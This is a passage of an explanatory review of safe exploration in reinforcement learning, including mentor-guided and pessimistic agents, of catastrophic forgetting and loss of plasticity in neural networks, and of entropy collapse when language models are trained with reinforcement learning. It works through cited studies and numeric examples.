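By the same calculation, any failure from step 9 onwards would stop this agent. A more patient agent, which discounted rewards by only 0.1 per cent per step, would keep testing for longer, but a failure after about step 1,000 would stop it too. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, trace the general problem to discounting. An agent that cares more about early rewards must start exploiting before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and explores too little to correct the prior's mistakes. They note that a Bayesian agent does become optimal in a standard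 class of ergodic environments if it looks further and further ahead over time.

### Priors that an agent never tests

Leike and Hutter's main result concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives some probability to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of an ideal learner. Leike and Hutter proved that experience may never correct a bad prior, even though AIXI rules out no computable environment. For any policy that a program could follow, there is a prior that makes AIXI stick to that policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some tiny reward, ε.

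Suppose the policy is never to leave the house, and ε is 0.1. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the prior gives a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 91 per cent, to a world that is normal while the agent stays indoors but gives zero reward for ever once it goes out. Going out is therefore worth at most about 0.09, even if the ordinary world outside is perfect, so the agent stays in as long as it expects at least 0.1 from doing so. Nothing that happens indoors is evidence against that world, so its probability stays at 91 per cent.

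Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With such a prior, AIXI can get stuck on any slot machine that pays something. When predicting random-looking bits, it can stick to a policy that gets only one in three right, which is worse than guessing. If it maximizes only the next reward, however, it predicts well, because threats about the future don't affect its choices.

The theorem shows that giving every possibility some probability is not enough to ensure learning. It doesn't show that real agents are likely to have these priors, because Leike and Hutter designed them to cause failure and consider them unnatural. But there is no agreed definition of a natural prior that would exclude the bad ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can reduce the problem. However, Cohen and colleagues proved that some agents, including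 a Thompson-sampling agent of this kind, would try everything.

### When stopping is reasonable

Cohen and colleagues think AIXI can reasonably decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much reward the agent already earns. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step, and an experiment would either raise this to 1 permanently with probability p or destroy the agent with probability q. The possible gain and loss are both 0.5 per step, so the experiment is worthwhile only if p is greater than q. If the agent already earns 0.9, it can gain only 0.1 but lose 0.9, so p must be more than nine times q.

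By this standard, the agent that stopped after step 100 did so because it was impatient and success was unlikely, not to avoid danger. Another failed test would have lost it only half a point. The agent that stayed indoors had a good reason to stop if its beliefs were right, but it had no evidence for them. It could not distinguish a real danger from an imaginary one without taking the risk or learning from someone who knew.

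Language-model agents face milder versions of this choice, for example before sending a message or making a payment. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that their mistakes also build on each other. An agent that makes an unchecked assumption at its second step may base every later step on it, so the best time to stop and check is before the first action it cannot undo.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

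Children face the same problem, and Cohen and colleagues note that parents partly solve it by making the child's surroundings nearly ergodic. A child may break an arm but not a neck, and ideally learns enough to judge which unknown dangers to avoid as an adult. When their agent, Mentee, needs to explore, a mentor helps more directly by choosing its actions. The mentor could be a human or an existing program that its designers trust.

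Mentee must decide when to hand over control. It estimates how much it would learn, about both the world and the mentor's policy, from letting the mentor act for m steps. The probability that it defers at a given step is the sum, over all m and all k from 0 to m − 1, of

min(1, ηV/m) / (m²(m + 1)),

where V is the information gain it expected k steps ago from m steps of mentoring, and η sets how readily it defers. Using past estimates makes the agent more likely to continue a stretch of mentoring that it has begun, which matters when a discovery takes several steps.

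Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee's probability of deferring to its mentor shrinks to zero, because it has only a finite amount to learn, and that its expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get from the same position. Both results assume that Mentee's prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty and that Mentee doesn't keep planning further ahead. An agent that always deferred would match the mentor too, but it could never do better and would take up all the mentor's time.

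They tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 gridworld containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps. The comparison shows the value of a mentor who knows about traps, but not how good Mentee's rule for deferring is, because the other agents had no mentor.

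Mentee explores safely if the mentor is safe, but this guarantee doesn't cover exploitation, when Mentee chooses its own actions. It can still destroy itself if it wrongly infers from past experience that some new action is good.

### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to close this gap by making the agent cautious when it exploits too. Their agent keeps its most probable models of the world, as many as it needs to cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them. To decide whether to defer to its mentor, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor according to their probabilities. It defers if the mentor, in that world, would beat the agent's worst-case estimate for itself by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

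Like Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor shrinks to zero. It also has a safety guarantee. If an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even know that it is possible, but the event must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

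The proof reverses the one for the "try everything" lemma. For any event that has never happened, such as an explosion, the agent has a model that matches reality until the first explosion and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, this model predicts everything as well as the true one, so no observation rules it out. A pessimistic enough agent always keeps it among its top models. Causing an explosion therefore has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. Under the dogmatic prior, an untested threat of this kind could make AIXI follow any policy, but here the mentor can show the agent that something it avoids is harmless.

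The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If β is the share of the agent's belief that its top models cover, the probability that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the agent's prior probability for the true model and c is the relative weight of the model with the zero-reward ending. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, β = 0.95 guarantees nothing because the bound exceeds 1, and lowering the bound to 1 per cent requires β = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period of mentoring, which would raise the agent's probability for the true model. They acknowledge that the agent cannot be computed in practice unless its set of models is very simple.

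The guarantee also covers beneficial events, so an agent that avoids causing the first explosion may also avoid causing the first cure for a disease. The agent can still improve on familiar behaviour. In one example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, since the mentor has already shown it both actions.

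*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler way to produce similar caution. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a huge loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, anything new offers the agent little extra gain and might bring that loss. The agent hands control to a mentor if the value it predicts falls to −1 or below. It also occasionally follows a randomly chosen mentor for a while, starting such a period at step t with probability t^(−1/3).

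Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's regret relative to its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), and that its own choices never trigger a sufficiently simple kind of unprecedented event before a mentor does. But mentoring declines slowly, because the mentored periods get longer as they get rarer. With a discount of 10 per cent per step, the random periods alone would still take up about 20 per cent of the steps around the millionth step, and about 3 per cent around the billionth.

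### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare the total rewards each would earn. If the agent goes to Hell and the mentor to Heaven, the agent's regret includes everything it loses afterwards. They object to judging an agent only from the state it has reached, because an agent already in Hell would then count as doing as well as possible. Ebtekar and Cohen's regret bound uses this more lenient comparison, so it relies on the separate safety result to rule out a mistake like entering Hell.

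*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that an agent that can ask for help also needs a way to decide when to ask. In Plaut and colleagues' method, the agent chooses a tentative action, then looks for a similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions of the mentor's choices.

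The method assumes that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. More precisely, the extra risk from using the mentor's action in a different situation is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the agent would need a measure of distance that put the two spots far apart.

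Given this assumption and some standard ones, they proved that both the agent's regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. Over time, the agent therefore performs almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. This holds even when some mistakes are permanent and the agent never sees the same situation twice. Earlier results of this kind, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues in 2019, covered only worlds with finitely many states, where the agent could eventually ask about every state.

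The improvement can be extremely slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Cutting the guaranteed average loss per step by a factor of ten then takes 10^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 10,000 times as many when n is 1 and 10²² times as many when n is 10. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

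In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) took a more practical approach, training an agent in simulated control tasks to recognise and avoid states it could not get out of, such as a robot arm having pushed an object off a table. If the agent entered such a state anyway, it asked for help. It needed less outside intervention than existing methods, but it could learn from these mistakes only because somebody could undo them.

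### Dependence on the mentor

Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who chooses actions to a supervisor who only blocks bad ones. They argue that a human might never stumble on a complicated and disastrous sequence of actions, yet fail to see the danger if an agent began to carry it out. A mentor doesn't need to recognise every such danger, but must be able to act safely in whatever situation the agent hands over. An agent learning to fly therefore needs a pilot as its mentor, and one learning surgery needs a surgeon.

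A careless mentor can still make a mistake that cannot be undone. The pessimistic agent avoids being the first to cause a disaster, but that guarantee no longer applies once the mentor has caused one. Asking for help less often doesn't remove the risk. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent never stops returning to its mentors, so if each period of mentoring had the same small chance of a fatal mistake, one would eventually happen.

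An overcautious mentor causes a different loss. If mentors never try a valuable option, Mentee and the pessimistic agent may never discover it. These agents may do better than their mentors, but they are guaranteed only to match them. Kosoy's earlier result is stronger. It shows that the agent's performance approaches the best possible even with a mediocre mentor, provided the mentor never takes an unsafe action and always has some chance of taking the best one.

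## Neural networks trained on one task after another

An agent with a careful mentor may avoid every trap and still lose its skills, because learning something new can destroy what it already knows. This problem is common in neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's error on its current examples. When the examples come from one task after another, the network can forget the old tasks and can also gradually get worse at learning new ones.

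### How new training destroys old skills

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, attribute catastrophic forgetting to different tasks using the same weights. Training on a new task changes weights that an earlier task still depends on.

A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. Both weights start at 0. The old task's error is lowest when a is 0 and doesn't depend on b, while the new task's error is lowest when a + b = 1. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 would solve both tasks. But the two weights affect the new task equally, so ordinary training moves them equally and stops when each is 0.5. This solves the new task but raises the old task's error, because the new examples don't penalize moving a away from 0.

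A network trained on a mixture of old and new examples would find weights that work for both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that networks trained this way don't forget, but the old examples have to remain available.

Forgetting can also be temporary. Meinert and colleagues describe a "stability gap", in which performance on earlier tasks drops sharply when a new task begins and later recovers. Researchers who test a network only at the end of each task can miss this drop.

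### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a method called elastic weight consolidation, which makes a weight harder to change the more it matters to an old task. When the network moves on to a new task, training minimises

L(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)².

Here L(θ) is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ\* is its value at the end of the old task. The number λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Fᵢ estimates how steeply the old task's error would rise if weight i moved. Each weight behaves as if tied to its old value by a spring, which is stiffer for weights that are more important to the old task.

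In a simple example, a single weight θ has a best value of 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one. The old task's error is θ²/2 and the new task's is (θ − 1)²/2, so both rise equally fast as θ moves away from its best value, and F is 1. The formula is then lowest at θ = 1/(1 + λ).

| Penalty strength (λ) | Final weight | Error on old task | Error on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
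| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.405 |

With no penalty, the network forgets the old task completely. With a penalty of 9, it keeps the old task almost intact and learns little of the new one.

A network with more weights can do better. In the two-weight example, the old task doesn't depend on b, so F is zero for b and the penalty doesn't restrict it. At any positive penalty strength, training then reaches a = 0 and b = 1, which solves both tasks. If the penalty treated both weights alike, with a strength of 9, each would stop at about 0.09. Their sum would be about 0.18 instead of 1, so the network would hardly learn the new task.

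Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in a network that classified handwritten digits. They made each new task by applying a new shuffle of the pixels to every image. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally greatly reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors.

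They also trained an agent on ten Atari games, scoring it up to 1 point per game, with the full point for human-level play or better. Its total stayed below 1 without the penalty, but it learned to play several games when the penalty was added. The agent also had a component for recognising which game it was playing, separate short-term memories for different games and a few weights specific to each game, so it did not rely on the penalty alone.

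In a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting on digit tasks, but found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient. This loss of efficiency can grow over a long series of tasks because the penalties add up. If nine earlier tasks each had a best value of 0 for the same weight and added a penalty of strength 1, the weight would move only to 0.1 for the tenth. Meinert and colleagues point out that such accumulated protection needs a way to relax obsolete constraints.

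### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Too strong a penalty is likely to make a network rigid, but networks can also become rigid when nobody has tried to protect their old skills.

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 2,000 tasks in turn. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They trained the network on 1,200 images per task and tested it on 200 others. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network, a much simpler model that only takes weighted sums of the pixels.

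This fall happened because the network had become worse at learning. Forgetting in the usual sense doesn't explain it, because each test covered only the pair of objects that the network had just studied. The later pairs were also no harder on average, since the researchers had put the pairs in random order.

Dohare and colleagues then examined networks that had been trained on 800 shuffled-digit tasks and found three changes. First, many units had become inactive, up to a quarter of them in one case. A common type of unit, called a ReLU, outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights don't affect the network's answers, so training doesn't adjust those weights and the unit stays inactive.

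Second, the weights had grown larger on average, which can make training unstable. Third, the network's internal representations had collapsed, meaning that many units carried redundant information. The researchers measured this with the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the relative strengths of the independent patterns in a layer's activity. If four patterns are equally strong, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97 per cent of the total strength and the others 1 per cent each, it is about 1.2, and the network has little variety to build on when the next task begins.

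These changes may not be the underlying causes. *AltNet* (2025) says that the precise cause remains unknown and cites research showing that, for any proposed sign of plasticity loss, one can construct cases where its correlation with that loss disappears or reverses.

### Forgetting and rigidity together

A network can forget easily and also learn poorly, so stability and plasticity are not simply opposites. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called Rainbow on a repeating sequence of Atari games, giving it 20 million frames of play before each switch. Rainbow did fairly well on its first visit to a game. Each time it returned, it had forgotten the game, learned it more slowly than before and typically finished with a worse policy. Eventually, it stopped improving at all in some games.

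Abbas and colleagues used Rainbow's first visit to each game to estimate how well an agent would do if it started from scratch at every switch. Such an agent would also have remembered nothing, but it would have learned each game as well as it did the first time. Rainbow eventually did worse than this estimate.

Rainbow's weights changed only 20 per cent as much on its tenth visit to the game Alien as on its first. The figure was 75 per cent for an agent that had played only Alien for the same total time. Only a tiny fraction of the units in the later layers of Rainbow's network were still active.

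The researchers then replaced each unit's output with two outputs, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, so that one was almost always active. The modified agent learned each game about as well on later visits as on the first, and sometimes better, but it still forgot every game between visits.

| Agent | Remembers old games | Can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, then frozen | Yes | No |
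| Restarted at every switch | No | Yes |
| Rainbow with paired outputs | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Rainbow | No | Less with each visit |

A single trade-off between learning new tasks and remembering old ones can't explain the last row, where networks fail at both. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) reports both failures in networks trained with Adam, a widely used training algorithm, and notes that methods for maintaining plasticity generally don't address forgetting.

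Abbas and colleagues averaged only five runs, because each experiment took more than a month, and they say their results don't prove that such failures will always occur. The problem was less widespread when the agent switched between versions of one game. It clearly lost plasticity in Breakout, but not in Freeway, and in only one version of Space Invaders.

The two failures might share a cause. In *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, Zhu and Jin (2026) found that networks whose representations collapsed more tended to forget more. They propose that a collapsed network has no spare room for a new task and so overwrites an old one. Their evidence is a correlation in fairly small networks. The Atari results also suggest that collapse does not fully explain forgetting, since keeping the units active restored learning but not memory.

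### Re-randomising little-used units

A new network learns well partly because its weights start out small, random and varied. Training gradually removes these advantages. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents a method for restoring them, called continual backpropagation. At each step, it gives new random incoming weights to a tiny proportion of the units, those that contribute least. Their outgoing weights start at zero so that the new units don't disturb the network's current answers, and a grace period gives them time to become useful before they can be replaced again. This resembles staff turnover in March's organisation, except that March's members left at random.

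Continual backpropagation preserved networks' ability to learn on the ImageNet tasks. In another test, networks learned to recognise 100 kinds of image, starting with five and adding five at a time. By the end, an ordinary network was 5 per cent less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 kinds. Continual backpropagation eliminated this gap.

A third test used a simulated ant-like robot that had to adapt its walk whenever the floor's friction changed. With a standard reinforcement-learning method, it did worse after each change. Even when the friction stayed the same, the robot learned to walk well but later failed. A learning agent's data changes as its behaviour changes, so it can lose plasticity even in a constant environment. Continual backpropagation largely prevented the decline, but it was very sensitive to its settings unless the researchers also slightly penalised large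 weights.

In Dohare and colleagues' ImageNet test, a penalty on large weights kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks without adding any randomness. Their conclusion that lasting learning requires a random component therefore looks too strong. In their robot test, however, the same penalty made the weights so small that the robot could not commit to good behaviour.

Meinert and colleagues note that continual backpropagation also does nothing specific to preserve old skills. It may re-randomise a unit that an old skill needs if that unit contributes little to the current task.

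### What each remedy costs

**Replay** mixes stored examples from old tasks with new ones, so that training favours weights that suit both. Meinert and colleagues describe a replay method called CLEAR, whose agent kept its earlier skills and learned a new test task about as quickly late in training as early on. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, found that loss of plasticity disappeared in several kinds of task when they used replay with Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They conjecture that this happens because Transformers can learn from stored examples as they process them, without changing their weights.

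In these tests, replay improved either stability or plasticity without obviously reducing the other. Its main drawback is the storage and computing it needs, which grow with the number of tasks if the network keeps examples of them all. Although the CLEAR experiments did not test this, replay could also do harm if an old skill became wrong, because the network would keep training on the stored examples of it.

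**Penalties** can help with either problem, depending on which values they pull the weights towards. Pulling weights towards their old values protects old skills but slows new learning. Pulling them towards zero can keep a network adaptable, but may also weaken the weights that an old skill depends on. A third kind of penalty applies to the network's answers instead of its weights. Learning without Forgetting, a method that Zhu and Jin tested, penalizes the new network for answering differently from a frozen copy of the old one. Reinforcement learning can also cause language models to forget, and developers can apply a similar penalty during that training.

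**Separate parameters** for each task give very strong protection against forgetting. PackNet, for example, removes the less useful weights after each task, freezes the rest and reuses the freed capacity for the next task. Freezing preserves what the network has learned but also prevents later training from improving it, and each task leaves fewer free weights. If each task took half of the remaining weights, less than 0.1 per cent would be free after ten tasks. Adding new weights for every task avoids this shortage, but the network keeps growing. Many of these methods also require a label identifying the current task.

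**Resets** restore plasticity by making some or all of the weights resemble those of a new network. A full reset erases every skill, and *AltNet* notes that performance can drop sharply when the reset network starts to act. A partial reset is hard to tune because it does little for plasticity if it is too weak and destroys useful knowledge if it is too strong.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, look for the smallest change that makes the weights suitable for new learning. A layer of a network can stretch some patterns in its input and shrink others. FIRE moves the layer's weights to the nearest setting that does neither. If W is the matrix of weights, the new matrix is

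W(WᵀW)^(−1/2).

If a layer triples the strength of one pattern and reduces another to a tenth, FIRE sets both factors to 1 while keeping the directions of the patterns. Reducing this stretching and shrinking provably limits inactivity and collapse, under some simplifying assumptions. FIRE did better than ordinary training and standard resets in tests on images, language and reinforcement learning, and added less than 1 per cent to training time.

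However, Han and colleagues assumed that the network still had access to past data, and they wanted to keep old knowledge mainly because it speeds up new learning. Their results therefore don't show that FIRE would preserve old skills without that data.

An extreme can still be the right choice. For example, Abbas and colleagues point out that a program that multiplies matrices doesn't need to keep learning once it works well enough. Developers of language models often freeze a model before release. When they want to add a lot of new information, they often train a new model from scratch on old and new data together. This avoids both failures but requires them to repeat the training.

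### Whether larger language models escape

Most of the experiments above used small networks, and larger ones have more spare units and weights. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, June 2026) tested whether size solves the problem. The researchers trained language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly its errors fell.

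Studying other languages at first made the larger models better at learning Vietnamese, but all the models eventually got worse at it. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million weights. The researchers summarised the pattern as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. A model ten times as large can therefore train about 6.7 times as long. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, after about 9 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point to earlier research that fits these figures. In that research, models with a billion weights became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent decline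 by then.

They conclude that size delays the loss but cannot prevent it. The delay could still be long enough to matter in practice. For a model with a trillion weights, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, about 86 times the size of the dataset that supplied the eight languages. That model would be more than 3,000 times larger than any they tested, so the figure is very rough. The measured effects were also small, around 1 or 2 per cent in the larger models.

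Three small models also lost plasticity without sudden changes of language, when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight. The model with 27 million weights returned to its initial level on the Vietnamese test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

None of the proposed causes fully explained the results. A model with 12 million weights became steadily worse at learning even though its share of inactive units had stopped rising. Another model, with 106 million weights, became worse at learning over 12 cycles while its weights shrank on average.

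### Whether the conflict is unavoidable

Researchers call the conflict between keeping old knowledge and gaining new knowledge the stability–plasticity dilemma. Anand and Precup (2023) argue in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning* that the dilemma remains even in a learner that stores its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each situation. Such a learner lacks the shared weights that cause much of the forgetting in neural networks.

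A learner might alternate between two tasks without being able to detect which one it is in. A door leads to 10 points in one task and to nothing in the other, and the learner stores the door's value in a table. If it averages all its experience, it values the door at 5, which is wrong in both tasks. If it follows recent experience, it learns the value 10, overwrites it with 0 after the switch and has to relearn it later. A bigger table doesn't help, because the tasks need different numbers in the same entry. A separate table for each task would help, but only if the learner could identify the current task.

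Anand and Precup solve this by adding two estimates, a permanent one that changes slowly and a transient one that changes fast. In the example, the permanent estimate of the door's value settles at 5, and the transient one learns to add or subtract 5. When the task changes, the learner resets the transient estimate to zero, so its first guess is wrong by 5, whereas a learner that had only followed recent experience would be wrong by 10. Anand and Precup proved that the permanent estimate settles at the average over all tasks, which gives the smallest expected squared error at the start of a new task.

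If the learner isn't told when the task changes, it can update the permanent estimate at fixed intervals. In *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner shrinks or resets the transient part after each update to maintain plasticity. This reduces the harm from the conflict but doesn't eliminate it, since the learner still starts each task with the wrong value.

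A conflict over individual weights in a neural network need not be a conflict for the whole network, because individual connections can be plastic while the network's behaviour is stable. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that many different sets of weights can produce the same answers. In the simplest case, a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of 1 and 6. In a larger network, the weights and internal activity can change a great deal while every answer stays the same.

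Braun and colleagues proved their results for two-layer linear networks, and simulations of nonlinear networks agreed with them. They also found that a network has much less of this freedom if its answers must withstand random disturbances to its weights. A network learns nothing new by moving between equivalent sets of weights. To learn without forgetting, it has to find weights that give the same answers on the old task and better ones on the new one.

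One set of weights can solve all the tasks if they are compatible and the network is large enough. The toy network could solve both its tasks with a = 0 and b = 1, and forgot the old one only because ordinary training led to different weights. The door example has no such solution because its tasks require different answers in the same situation, so the learner needs a clue about which task it faces. Meinert and colleagues therefore distinguish forgetting from a failure to recognise the current objective, in which an agent still has the right skill but uses the wrong one.

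## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step, its policy gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the model picks one. Writing a text therefore takes a long series of small choices, most of them nearly certain. Developers first train the model to imitate existing text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, which starts from a policy that already works fairly well. They want to improve that policy without destroying the model's other skills or letting it settle too early on one way of answering.

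### Training on checkable answers

A program can check some answers, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward is the result of this check, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that such a reward arrives only at the end of an answer, which makes it hard to tell which steps deserve credit.

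A common training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and compares them. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, so an unnecessary step in a correct answer gets as much credit as the crucial one.

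If all eight answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens in less than 1 per cent of groups when the model is right half the time, but in 66 per cent when it is right 95 per cent of the time.

### Why rewarding success narrows the choices

Suppose a model knows two correct ways to solve a problem. It uses method A 50 per cent of the time and method B 10 per cent of the time, and gets the answer wrong the other 40 per cent. Both methods always earn a reward of 1, but the model uses A five times as often, so A gets five times as much reinforcement and the model comes to use it even more. If training follows the average update in small steps, then by the time only 1 per cent of answers are wrong, the model uses A 96 per cent of the time and B 3 per cent, even though B always gives the right answer. If training had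 removed the wrong answers and kept the original ratio of A to B, the model would now use B 16.5 per cent of the time.

The model's entropy over these three outcomes falls from 1.36 bits to 0.27. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) shows how to divide this kind of total into uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct, variety among correct answers, and variety among wrong answers. In this example, uncertainty about success falls from 0.97 bits to 0.08, and the variety that comes from having two correct methods falls from 0.39 to 0.19. Training is supposed to remove uncertainty about success, but here it has also removed half of the useful variety.

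Researchers call a severe fall of this kind entropy collapse. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) explain that making a likely token more likely lowers entropy, while making an unlikely token more likely raises it. The effects reverse when training makes a token less likely. A model that has learned from a lot of text usually favours good tokens already, so training mostly rewards likely tokens and entropy drops.

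Entropy can fall quickly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion weights. Its average entropy per token began at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 training steps and soon approached zero. (These papers use natural logarithms, so a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69.) In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, GRPO removed nearly 90 per cent of the entropy.

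### Trading entropy for a higher score

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how a model's score rises as its entropy falls. In runs that did nothing to preserve entropy, they found that

R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is the score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Suppose a is 1 and b is 1.5. The model scores 15 per cent when its entropy is 0.3, 39 per cent when it is 0.1 and 50 per cent when it reaches zero. The formula therefore predicts a ceiling of b − a, which further training cannot raise because the model has no entropy left to lose.

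Most of the exchange of entropy for higher scores happens early in training. Cui and colleagues found that, across 11 models from four families, the first twelfth of training used up 73 per cent of the entropy and produced 76 per cent of the total gain in score.

According to this formula, a model with less entropy always has a higher score, so the formula is no reason to keep entropy high for its own sake. But it also implies that improvement stops when the entropy runs out. A remedy has to change this relation so that a model can improve while losing less entropy. The formula summarizes particular runs and may not hold for other training methods.

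A narrowed model may also gain less from repeated attempts. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, while the trained model solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and the other never. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45 per cent on average and the original 10 per cent. With 64 attempts at each, the original almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one. The extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to identify the correct answer.

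In 2025, researchers disputed whether reinforcement learning gave language models new abilities or only brought out existing ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which untrained models caught up with trained ones when both had many attempts, which suggested that training only brought out existing abilities. Other experiments found that trained models produced solutions the original models never did. Later work on artificial tasks offered a way to reconcile these results. It found that training extended a model's abilities if the model had already learned the component skills. The dispute concerned the models and training runs of that time, so it does not establish limits on current ones.

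Entropy collapse may also make a model's confidence less reliable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more severely entropy collapsed, the less closely a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

### Five versions of a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes repeated attempts to prevent collapse in an agent with 4 billion weights that answered questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two options, the split would have gone from roughly 95/5 to 99/1. The agent's answers to each question became so similar that they earned similar rewards, which left it little to learn from. The problem was easy to miss because the run did not crash.

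Versions two and three added an entropy bonus. A small bonus did not stop entropy from collapsing, and a large one made the agent spread its probability over so many tokens that its text became incoherent. Verma found no fixed value that worked throughout a run, because the pressure towards collapse changed during training.

Version four let unlikely tokens gain probability faster. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and Verma warns that researchers who ran only a short test could have concluded that the change had solved the problem.

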